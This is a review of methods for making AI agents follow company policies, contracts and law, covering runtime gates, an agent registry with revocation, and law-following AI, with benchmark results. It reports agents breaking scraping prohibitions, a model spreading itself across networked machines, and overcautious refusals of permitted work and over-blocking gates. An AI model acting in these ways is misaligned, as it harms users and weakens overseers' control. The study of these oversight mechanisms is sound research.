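The gate accepts facts from tool results and the customer's messages, but never from what the agent writes. The airline's policy requires a customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. If the agent could meet this condition by writing "the customer has agreed", an agent that had misunderstood the customer would pass the check meant to catch the misunderstanding. The gate can instead use the database to establish when Maria booked and her message to establish whether she agreed.

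NOMOS also accepts each confirmation for only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one recorded conversation, the customer approved a booking, but the agent's call to make it failed because of a formatting mistake. The agent tried again without asking, the gate blocked it, and the agent handed the customer over to a human. The rule guards against a second attempt that differs from what the customer approved, but here the booking was the same and the customer still did not get it.

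A more precise method ties the confirmation to its content. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate that accepts a confirmation only for the exact proposal the customer saw, and only if the relevant records have not changed since. The gate also denies any call when the data needed to check a rule are missing, even if the rule is a prohibition.

### Fewer violations, and sometimes fewer actions

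Yu and colleagues tested their gate with Gemma-4-26B as both the agent and the customer. This open-weight model is small enough for a company to run itself. They repeated the airline test with Llama-3.3-70B, using the same ten rules. They measured violations with separate hand-written rules and counted only calls that change the database.

| | Airline, Gemma | Retail, Gemma | Airline, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
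| Violating calls, no gate | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 86.9% (359 of 413) |
| Violating calls, gate | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |
| Tasks completed, no gate | 39.2% | 52.4% | 22.8% |
| Tasks completed, gate | 47.6% | 50.2% | 46.8% |

Gemma's airline gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but its estimated probability of completing the same task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, a statistically significant increase. The small drop in retail was not statistically significant.

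On the airline tasks, the gate works partly by keeping the agent from acting. Gemma made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, and Llama made only 28 in 250 conversations. Many airline tasks call for a refusal, so an agent that does very little can score well. The retail result is better evidence that the agent's actions improved, because the number of changes there hardly fell.

The confirmation rule caused 61% of the blocks in the airline tests and 84% in retail. The team required a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rate without the gate falls to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. With the gate, the rates are 2.6% and 5.3%. This is still a large reduction, but almost half of the airline's original rate depended on how the team read one sentence.

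The gate also cannot enforce a clause that the compiler missed. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses that had no compiled rule, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's 12.

Hand-written gates have produced similar gains. Reddy and colleagues used four to raise GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same improvement. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The gates added little in retail, where the tools already check many of the rules. For example, the cancellation tool returns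 an error unless the order is still pending.

### A login rule that blocked the login tools

The shop's policy requires the agent to establish who the customer is at the start of the conversation. In 4 of the 53 retail candidates, the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. This included the two tools that look up a customer's identity, so nobody could have logged in. RESOLVE has a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and it removed those two from the rule.

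Yu and colleagues counted the defects of this kind, in which a rule names real tools but cannot work properly:

| Defect | Airline, 79 candidates | Retail, 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Needs a detail that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool could satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
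| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After repairs, rejections and merging of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. The team ran the compiler on another batch of candidates with all checks off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes. For the airline, which has no login tool, it wrote a login rule that would have blocked all 14 of the agent's tools.

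These checks cannot detect when a working rule has the wrong meaning. The phone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every check in RESOLVE.

The team found the problem by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. A replay like this requires almost no resources and finds rules that obstruct ordinary work. It did not flag the basic economy rule because it flags only rules that would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful conversations.

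### What the rules can refer to

A gate that checks only the current call would miss much of the airline's policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks the policy into 43 requirements, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. NOMOS handles some of these with conditions such as "the customer has confirmed", but a programmer has to write each condition in advance. Other designs let rule authors specify more about earlier events.

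AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, is among the simplest. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent transfers money, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not (the exclamation mark means "not"), it asks the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, make it reconsider or carry out a different action, whereas NOMOS can only allow or block actions. The language has no way to express "after" or "since", so a rule about earlier events requires a programmer to write a check that keeps track of them.

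Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules for agents that do physical tasks such as cooking and cleaning. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which events could have influenced which others. Its rules are in Datalog and can follow these links through any number of steps. A company might write:

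```
has_secret(E)  if  confidential_input(E)
has_secret(E)  if  depends_on(E, D) and has_secret(D)

deny(A)        if  external_email(A) and has_secret(A)
```

Suppose an agent reads a confidential merger plan, summarises it and emails the summary to a supplier. The email never mentions the plan, but it depends on the summary, which depends on the file. The second rule passes the label "secret" along this chain, and the third blocks the email. AgentSpec would need custom code to do the same. However, FORGE treats each message as depending on everything in the model's context, so it could also block an email that didn't use the plan.

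The links can run from one agent to another. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that assess drug side effects. An agent needed a supervisor's approval in the same session before it could consult the US drug-label database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With it they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. On tau2-bench, FORGE raised the average success of three frontier models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

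Monitors based on temporal logic, the notation that the Munich group used for traffic rules, deal with order and timing. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, study rules of this form, simplified here:

```
ALWAYS ( delete(x)  =>  ONCE[0 to 24 h] approved(x) )
```

LeanGuard, the gate that ties confirmations to proposals, can enforce a rule that the agent may delete something only if somebody approved deleting that same thing in the past 24 hours. Its rules can also use SINCE to require that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 such rules for the three tau2-bench businesses. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it. Their average success rate fell from 72.7% without the gate to 70.9% when refusals came with explanations (not a significant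 change) and to 68.9% when they did not.

Sankar's team also proved in Lean that the gate applies its rules exactly as the logic defines them. As with Catala's compiler, the proof does not show that the rules match the policy.

Temporal rules can catch an agent that skips a required step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. Each tool call looked normal by itself, but the agent used its estimate of the camera's movement to pick out moving objects without first running the required check on that estimate.

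How well such rules work depends on the logs they run on. Kekatos and colleagues found that widely used recordings of agents seldom include approvals and never include timestamps. When approvals aren't recorded, a rule that requires one flags almost every deletion or payment as a violation, which is why their rules fired on 29% of harmless runs. A company that wants to use such rules must first record who approved each action and when.

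### A study that found no clear benefit

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) reported 2,160 conversations on the same airline and retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents. In 11.1% of all the conversations without gates, the agent changed the database although the task called for no change. Im's gates did not reduce this significantly. With GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, outcomes tended to be worse with the gates. Seventeen conversations had the right outcome only without them, and four only with them.

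Im's gates worked very differently from NOMOS. GPT-4.1-mini judged each proposed change from an excerpt of the conversation, which contained at most the last 20 messages and the first 800 characters of each. In one case the agent proposed a legitimate change to a pending order. The word "pending" came at character 950 of the order record, so the excerpt cut it off and the checker rejected the change five times. In another case the excerpt left out the customer's login. Im traced the problem in these two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

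Only the strictest of Im's three gate settings could block a change. The mildest only recorded the objection, and the middle one prompted the agent to try again but let the last attempt through.

The two studies also counted violations differently. Im counted a change as a violation only if the task called for no change at all. In retail, this happened in only 2 of 240 conversations without gates, which left almost no violations for gates to prevent. Yu's team, unlike Im, also counted a correct booking made without the customer's "yes", and missing confirmations made up most of what NOMOS blocked.

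Im's result is probably not mainly due to using a language model as the checker. Yu and colleagues had a language model read the whole conversation before each change, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did with the compiled rules. The agent did much worse when they switched the checker to a local model. This suggests that a checker needs the full record and a capable model, though neither team tried the other's checker or measure.

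Im's main finding is that it is hard to tell whether an agent obeyed the policy. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. A GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The two human reviewers agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time, and 74% after meeting to align their criteria.

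The rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations had a similar problem. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 calls, it agreed with those rules about half the time. In 30 of the 77 disagreements, the records showed that Claude was wrong, and in three that the counting rules were. Another 43 depended on how to read the company's one-sentence rule about getting a "yes" as confirmation, which allowed two defensible counts.

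### From company policy to public law

Much of this method would work equally well for a statute. A login rule that blocks the login tools is broken whoever wrote it, and an agent should not be able to vouch for a customer's consent under any law. The earlier step of listing the conditions would be harder for a statute. The airline's policy is 167 lines long and covers the same cabins, bags and bookings as the agent's tools, so a condition such as "the cabin is basic economy" matches a field in the database.

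Section 29 of Australia's credit Act does not mention tools, so before a gate could apply it to a loan-arranging agent, somebody would have to decide which tool calls count as engaging in a credit activity. Submitting an application probably does, but sending a customer a comparison of three lenders may not. The answer depends on definitions elsewhere in the Act, on regulations and on court decisions. A lender cannot amend the Act if it is unclear, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy. The airline, for example, could add a sentence saying that one "yes" covers several changes.

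Statutes also impose duties to act, such as reporting a data breach within 72 hours. A gate that can block an unlawful loan cannot enforce this kind of duty, because a shop that does nothing makes no call to block. AgentSpec can start an action in response to an event, and VIGIL checks at the end of a run whether the agent did what it had to do. But the run may end days before the deadline, so another system has to track the duty.

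Wrongful refusals can also be more serious. A company whose gate blocks a valid request to erase personal data may be breaking the law, whereas an airline that refuses a permitted upgrade annoys a customer.

Some legal conditions depend on what a person intended, which logs do not record directly. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. Aircraft with the protective medical marking may not carry ammunition, so a monitor stops such a flight from crossing the front line if the text of its cargo list mentions ammunition. The monitor needs only the cargo list to stop the flight, but it cannot establish whether anyone meant to deceive the enemy, which would make the flight the more serious offence of perfidy.

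Purpose is similarly hard to observe. Under the GDPR, a company that collected data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another, and an agent can switch tasks in seconds. In September 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, announced a project to test whether existing machine-readable vocabularies can express this rule and whether software can enforce it when an agent uses company data. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* does not answer either question.

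For now, companies can check their agents against the law indirectly. A lender's compliance staff can interpret the credit Act, write a short policy that refers to the loan agent's own tools, and compile that policy into a gate. The gate enforces the lender's interpretation of the Act. If that interpretation treats any credit licence as sufficient, the gate will allow loans that the Act forbids and log no violations.

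## Contracts that an AI agent evaluates before it acts

A gate like NOMOS checks an airline's agent against a policy that the airline wrote and can change on its own, whereas a contract binds two parties and a court can enforce it. Two proposals from 2026 would have an agent, or software attached to it, evaluate a contract or similar legal document before each action. One is a small demonstration, and the other is a plan for an entire legal infrastructure.

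### A guard dog with a three-sentence contract

Wiles, who had GPT-4 translate legal rules into code, also wrote a contract for an imaginary robot guard dog called Fluffy. Its maker, Fluffy Corp (AI), is an equally imaginary company that AI runs without human help. In paraphrase, the contract has these terms:

1. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or Fluffy Corp gets a poor rating.
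2. Fluffy must not go more than 200 metres from the home.
3. Fluffy may use its taser.

Wiles turned the contract into three rules in Wolfram Language, shown here in simplified notation:

```
stop(person, distance, time):
    if distance <= 100 and time is night
    then OBLIGATION to stop the person
    else NO OBLIGATION

stay(distance):
    if distance <= 200
    then OBLIGATION to stay within 200 m
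    else VIOLATION

taser(condition):
    if condition is true
    then PERMISSION to use the taser
    else NO PERMISSION
```

He ran them on five scenarios, using only some of the rules in the last two:

| Scenario | Stop | Stay | Taser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Night, person at 80 m | Obligation | Obligation | Permission |
| 2. Night, person at 150 m | No obligation | Obligation | No permission |
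| 3. Day, person at 150 m | No obligation | Obligation | No permission |
| 4. Fluffy at 250 m | – | Violation | – |
| 5. Taser condition true | – | – | Permission |

Fluffy's control software could use these results to choose an action, and an investigator could read them afterwards. If Fluffy failed to stop a burglar, the record would show whether the first rule had applied and what distance and time it had used. Nobody would need to understand the neural network that moves the robot. Wiles bases his case for computational law on the idea that people can govern an AI system by stating its duties and checking whether it met them, even if they cannot follow its reasoning.

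### Does the code match the contract?

Wiles writes that all five results match the contract's intent, but they do not all match its words. The contract permits the taser without any condition, yet the code denies permission in scenarios 2 and 3. He prefers a robot that may do only what a rule expressly permits. That is a sensible default for a taser, but this contract expressly permits the taser. The condition the code adds is just a true-or-false value that he typed in for each scenario, so the record could show that Fluffy had permission to fire at somebody without showing why.

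The poor rating is missing from the code. The first rule determines whether Fluffy has a duty to stop somebody, but no rule checks whether Fluffy did so, and nothing could trigger the penalty without that check.

Earlier in the same paper, Wiles rebuilt the core of input/output logic, the system behind the DAPRECO encoding of the GDPR. The guard dog's rules are ordinary if-statements that do not use this logic, although he criticises GPT-4 for abandoning it in the same way when it encoded the satellite rule. His version of the logic would not have been enough for the penalty clause, because it does not cover duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty.

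The five scenarios also don't test the first rule's condition about night. In the only daytime scenario, the person is 150 metres away, too far to trigger the duty at any hour. If a programmer deleted the night condition, all five results would stay the same, but Fluffy would start stopping daytime visitors such as the postman. In the first three scenarios, Wiles also entered the person's distance from the home as Fluffy's own distance. A robot that did this would report a violation even when it was on the doorstep, if somebody was walking past 250 metres away.

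These mistakes are easy to fix in such a small program. But the code and the contract are two documents that disagree about the taser, and neither establishes which one prevails. This matters because Wiles presents them as a single document, so that no developer has to interpret one to write the other.

Wiles acknowledges other gaps. His facts are snapshots, including a webcam picture in which he plays the intruder, while a real robot would have to update its facts constantly. The rules have no way to resolve conflicts, so if two people approached from opposite sides, Fluffy would have two duties it could not perform at once. "Stop" could mean warn, block or tackle. The code also has nothing that makes Fluffy follow the rules.

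### Enforcement through power, computing and access

Wiles argues that enforcement ultimately means controlling energy and information. A prison restricts a person's access to both. For a machine, energy means electricity and computing time, and information means access to data, networks and the devices through which it acts. Authorities could cut an AI system's computing budget for a minor violation and switch it off for a serious one, then switch it back on if they had made a mistake. They could also measure how much computing it used without understanding its reasoning. His milder measures include ratings, charging an agent's electricity to the people it works for, and requiring a minimum number of human approvals.

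Cutting power or access is a good way to stop a machine, provided that people still control the sockets, as Wiles notes. It is less clear that the threat of a power cut would make a machine behave better, and he offers no evidence that it would. A cut after a violation also comes too late for the person Fluffy has tased. That person would want compensation, but Fluffy cannot pay it, and the contract provides only for a poor rating.

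### Registering agents to a responsible person

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) starts with the question of who answers for an agent's actions. It describes a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which participating organisations deal with an agent only if it has an entry in an independent registry. The entry ties the agent to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, who is responsible for what the agent does.

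The public entry shows that the agent belongs to somebody, without naming that person, and that nobody has revoked its authority. The registrar knows the name and discloses it where the law requires. Trading partners learn it from the agent's credentials or their own contracts. An agent that creates another agent must register it too, and the new agent cannot have more authority than its creator. *Computational Jurisprudence* (2026) independently proposes the same limit on delegation, adds proofs that an agent complied, and reports first measurements on agent payments.

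Other registration schemes do less to control an agent while it is acting. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed several tiers of registration for agents, with a financial bond required at the highest tier. His scheme deals with misconduct afterwards, through liability, the bond and a dispute procedure. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems and their providers but does not use it to control what those systems do. Blycha and colleagues would attach enforceable rules to each registry entry.

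Registration would identify somebody to hold responsible when an agent causes harm, but it would not prevent every harm, and it would cover only the agents that people register. Participating organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, so the scheme would become more useful as more organisations joined.

### Pairing text with code

AULA relies mainly on two kinds of legal document. A mandate sets out what an organisation allows its own agent to do, such as how much it may spend, and who decides unclear cases. A relationship contract governs how two organisations' agents deal with each other and who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

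These contracts can pair a clause in ordinary language with a clause in code, and the code does not have to restate the text. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, the text requires an agent to act "as a good agent". The code requires it to contact its company five times every 24 hours for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

While the agent is working, the coded clause determines what the agent may do. The same facts always give the same result, so an investigator can rerun the decision later. The parties can also appoint an evaluator (a person, a language model or a combination) to judge the action against the contract's text. The evaluator might notice that the agent is following the code but misleading the ticket seller, and refer the purchase to a person. It also judges clauses that have no code. By default, its opinion is advisory.

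If the parties later go to court, the ordinary-language text prevails over the code unless they have agreed otherwise. Fluffy's contract needs a rule like this. Fluffy's owner and maker could keep the broad permission in the text and agree on a narrower condition for the taser in the code.

Blycha and colleagues argue that their method avoids the usual objection that nobody can write "reasonable" as code, because it does not try to encode the term. But passing the coded check is then little evidence of whether the agent behaved reasonably. Pairing code with text can also make silent errors harder to find. When code is supposed to restate the text, any difference between them is an error, but in AULA a difference may be deliberate, so a reviewer has to find out what the parties meant.

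A clause can also refer to legislation, in which case the system looks up the version in force and records which version it applied. If nobody has coded the provision, as would be the case for most laws today, either the evaluator judges the action against the text or a person decides.

### One purchase, checked by both firms

Blycha and colleagues give a sample request for a purchase worth 12,000 Australian dollars. Suppose that a retailer's agent is buying a data licence from a supplier's agent. Before it can order, a program called the legal interlock confirms that the running agent is the registered one. The interlock then checks the order against the retailer's mandate and its contract with the supplier. There are four possible results:

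- Allow the order.
- Deny it.
- Escalate it to a named person.
- Forward it to the system that holds the agent's full legal record, if the decision depends on facts that the interlock does not have.

The order is within the agent's limit, so the interlock allows it. The agent then sends the supplier a request, which looks roughly like this without its technical details:

```
agent          Australian registry entry 3K9F
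may            negotiate, purchase
limit          A$50,000
purpose        data licensing
valid until    31 December 2026
contract       version 3
this act       purchase, A$12,000
```

The supplier's own interlock checks that the agent is registered, that both firms are using version 3 of their contract, that nobody has revoked the agent's authority, and that the purchase is within its limits. In the sample, a reply allowing the purchase comes two seconds after the request. The details of the order stay between the two firms unless one of their legal documents provides otherwise. Each firm keeps a record of the decision, and software later compares the records to confirm that both interlocks applied the same terms.

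The retailer's interlock would normally refer an order of A$60,000 to a named person for a decision, because the amount exceeds the agent's mandate. It would deny outright any dealing that the contract between the firms does not permit.

The sample request specifies what the agent may buy but not what it is ordering, so the supplier's software would have to inspect the order itself to confirm that it is for data. None of these checks would show that the retailer already owns the same data.

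### Revoking an agent's authority

If the retailer finds that its agent keeps buying unneeded data, it can revoke the agent's authority. The agent's interlock then blocks further purchases, and any agents that the agent created lose their authority too. The supplier's interlock also receives the revocation and rejects the old credential. This works without the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent's interlock runs somewhere the agent cannot tamper with it.

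Legally, a revocation may take longer to take full effect. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound to a trading partner who has not heard of the revocation. AULA would usually shorten this period, but a supplier that missed the message could keep accepting the credential until it expired. The sample credential lasts from September to the end of December, so a careful company would want a much earlier expiry date.

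Revocation also does not stop an agent from running. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. AULA would not shut down such copies; participating organisations would only refuse to deal with them. Cutting their power, as Wiles suggests, would require finding the machines first.

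Blycha and colleagues propose building the check into robots' hardware, so that revoking a robot's authority would physically stop it. This would provide some of the enforcement that Fluffy lacks, but they report no tests of it.

### Does permission to log in amount to authority?

Blycha and colleagues argue that technical permission does not establish legal authority. The retailer's agent may have a valid key to the supplier's ordering system, but the key does not show that the retailer agreed to spend A$60,000. This distinction is correct, and it already causes trouble for banks. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report in *American Banker* that banks were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley said that banks had no agreed way to verify an agent or establish what the customer had authorised.

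The further claim that existing law cannot manage these risks is weaker, and some of the cited cases count against it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading platform reversed trades that a customer's software made at about 250 times the market price. The customer sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected the platform's defence that the trades were a mistake. An Australian statute provides that a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step. None of these results depended on a registry of agents.

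Technical permission can help create legal authority. If the retailer gives its agent a key and pays for its orders month after month, the supplier may reasonably conclude that the agent is authorised. The retailer could then be bound by an order it never approved, under what lawyers call ostensible authority. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether one of their own credentials could have the same effect, even if it overstated what the company had allowed.

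AULA's main contribution would therefore be better evidence of who was responsible for an agent and what they had authorised. This could avoid a lot of argument, especially when several firms' agents contribute to the same loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that private law could generally deal with accidental harm from AI. It left open how to attribute harm that several systems cause together, and how to treat agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

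But two firms could get much of this evidence from an ordinary contract, a list of approved agents and reliable logs. Blycha and colleagues have not shown that simpler arrangements would fail, though they call infrastructure like AULA a precondition for any economy that includes autonomous machines.

### An untested design with patents pending

Blycha and colleagues have no results yet. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, and they plan to publish the findings separately. They have not measured how much the checks slow an agent down. They say AULA prevents certain failures "by construction", but they describe these statements as design claims that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks.

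The closest evidence they cite comes from Kereopa-Yorke and Praino at Flinders University, who put a layer of fixed rules around four leading language models. The rules improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. But the models answered only single questions about public services, and the two researchers excluded agents from their recommendations.

Blycha and colleagues concede several limits that would remain even if the simulations went well. Poorly drafted clauses could do more harm than good. For most transactions, the system would not detect that two firms had applied different terms until after their agents had acted. A person could approve an escalated request without reading it properly. Outsiders harmed by the agents would usually have to rely on the ordinary courts, because the contract between the firms would not cover them.

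Most of the researchers work for Nooriam, an Australian company that has filed provisional patent applications on the architecture. Three of them also work for LexChip, which has filed one on the hardware. Nooriam maintains the protocols that registries and agents would use to exchange information. Anyone could implement those protocols, but the paper grants no patent licence.

Blycha and colleagues also recommend that governments make registration a condition of economic activity, which could create a large market for both companies. Their argument may still be right, but before making registration compulsory, a government should wait for the simulation results and have someone outside the two companies reproduce them.

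## Law-following AI: agents that read the law in ordinary language

In the AULA design, an evaluator can read a contract's ordinary-language text and judge whatever the code leaves out. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents do this themselves, with statutes and court decisions as well as contracts. An agent would refuse to break the law even if the person it works for told it to. Nobody would have to translate the law into code first, because language models can already read it.

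The proposal is aimed at future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require these agents to obey every law, and care most about core criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law on injuring others. They would also let an agent take some legal risks, since it is often unclear whether an action is legal.

### Loyal agents and "AI henchmen"

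An agent can serve its user loyally and still break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent an "AI henchman" if it obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They expect people to want such agents, because any legal limit on an agent can stop it from doing what its user wants. An AI henchman would also have no reason to testify against its user in return for a lighter sentence.

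O'Keefe and colleagues would rule out henchmen by making agents "legal actors", which have duties under the law but need not have rights. Babies, by contrast, have rights but hardly any duties. An agent could therefore have a duty not to commit fraud without being a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues write that we blame the attacker for a stabbing and not the knife, but that if a knife could detect that it was about to kill someone and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

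Nobody can fine or imprison an agent in any useful sense, so its duty would mainly be a standard for judging the people who built or deployed it. O'Keefe and colleagues would require those people to make sure the agent follows the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), includes a simpler option in which developers could design agents to obey the rules that would apply to a human, whether or not those rules legally bind the agent. Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI similarly refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

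Many offences also depend on what a person knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating an agent as knowing whatever is in its input, or using its written reasoning as evidence of its aims. A simpler approach is to look only at the act. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone's property complies with a ban on doing so, whatever it knows.

### Proof before deployment

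The case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue the agent, because it is not a "person" under that law. The state may also be immune, which would leave him with no one to sue.

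They also worry about dictatorship. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI agents that carried out any order would remove this safeguard.

O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before a government uses it in a sensitive role. The agent might have to reach a minimum score on a test, and Congress could declare void any official act carried out by an agent that had not passed. They are less sure what to require of private companies. One of their milder suggestions is to make developers publish their test results.

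Law-following AI leaves some hard questions open. If an agent is unsure what the law means, it could follow its own reading or predict what a court would decide. A prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon, since neither makes the act legal. One judge's ruling could also change the behaviour of every agent at once. And in a dictatorship, agents that strictly followed the law would help enforce the dictator's laws.

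### One deletion request, handled two ways

A litigation hold is an instruction to keep records that may be evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a forklift injures a visitor to a food company's warehouse in March 2026. The company's lawyers issue a hold on all records about the accident. The notice names three employees and covers January to June. In November, a manager asks the company's AI agent to free up storage by deleting the warehouse's emails from before July.

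A programmer could encode the hold like this:

```
deny_delete(E)  if  active(H) and covered(E, H)

covered(E, H)   if  in_mailbox(E, P) and named_in(P, H)
                and sent_on(E, D) and in_period(D, H)
```

E is an email, H is the hold, P is a person and D is a date. A gate with these rules blocks the agent from deleting emails from the hold period in the three employees' mailboxes. It always gives the same result for the same request, and an auditor can trace each refusal to the notice. The company could prove that the gate never lets the agent delete a covered email while the hold is active.

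But one of the other emails is from a mechanic who warned in February that the forklift's brakes were failing. The notice does not name him, and neither he nor the person he wrote to is among the three employees, so the gate lets the agent delete what may be the most important evidence in the case. The hold covers all records about the accident, but the programmer encoded it as a list of mailboxes because software can easily check which mailbox an email is in.

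An agent that read the notice could recognise that the mechanic's email matters. It might also find a letter from a second visitor's lawyer about another accident, for which nobody has issued a hold. In the United States, a company can have a duty to keep evidence as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The agent could set those emails aside and ask the legal department about them. A henchman could understand all this and still delete the emails if it thought nobody would find out.

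Having an agent read the law in ordinary language has its own weaknesses. The agent might miss one email among 40,000, believe a manager who wrongly says the case has been settled, or give a different answer when somebody rephrases the request. Its explanation might not show what led to its decision. It might also be too cautious and refuse to delete anything, including personal data that a customer has a right to have erased.

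### Coverage against proof

O'Keefe and colleagues object that earlier scholars imagined hard-coding a small, fixed set of rules into a system before deployment. They are right that an agent that reads the law can cover far more of it. The Catala team needed eight hours to encode about 15% of one section of the US tax code, whereas an agent can look up any published statute and start following an amendment the day it takes effect. It can also deal with words such as "reasonable", which a person encoding the law usually has to leave to somebody else.

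Encoding is better when people need to know in advance what a system will do. Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance, from probabilities to formal guarantees, as a design choice. Tests show only how often an agent obeyed in the cases tested, while a proof can cover every case. The proof's value still depends on how well the rules were encoded.

The two methods also fail differently. The faulty gate would allow the deletion of the mechanic's email every time, so the mistake is easy to reproduce and fix once somebody notices it. A reading agent might get the same request wrong once in fifty attempts and then get it right when an investigator tries to reproduce the error.

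The company could use both. The gate would protect the three mailboxes whatever the agent decided, and the agent would read the remaining emails and refer doubtful ones to a lawyer. A misreading could still destroy evidence, but not in the mailboxes where the lawyers expected to find most of it.

### Agents that read the rules and break them

O'Keefe and colleagues based their confidence in AI models' legal reasoning partly on GPT-4's results on the LegalBench benchmark, where it applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but it is less clear that an agent that can read a law will obey it.

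In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to scrape, or automatically collect the content of, the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. When simply asked to scrape a page, five agents almost never complied with the prohibition, while the sixth, Grok, complied 11% of the time.

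The researchers then varied the instructions. This table shows how often each agent obeyed the prohibition:

| Agent | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
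| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

Reading the rules was not enough to make GPT-5.2 follow them. When it received links, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it still scraped most of the prohibited sites. Claude's 99.7% is weak evidence that it followed the rules, because it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that had no such prohibition. The instruction to ignore the rules seems to have made it refuse almost everything.

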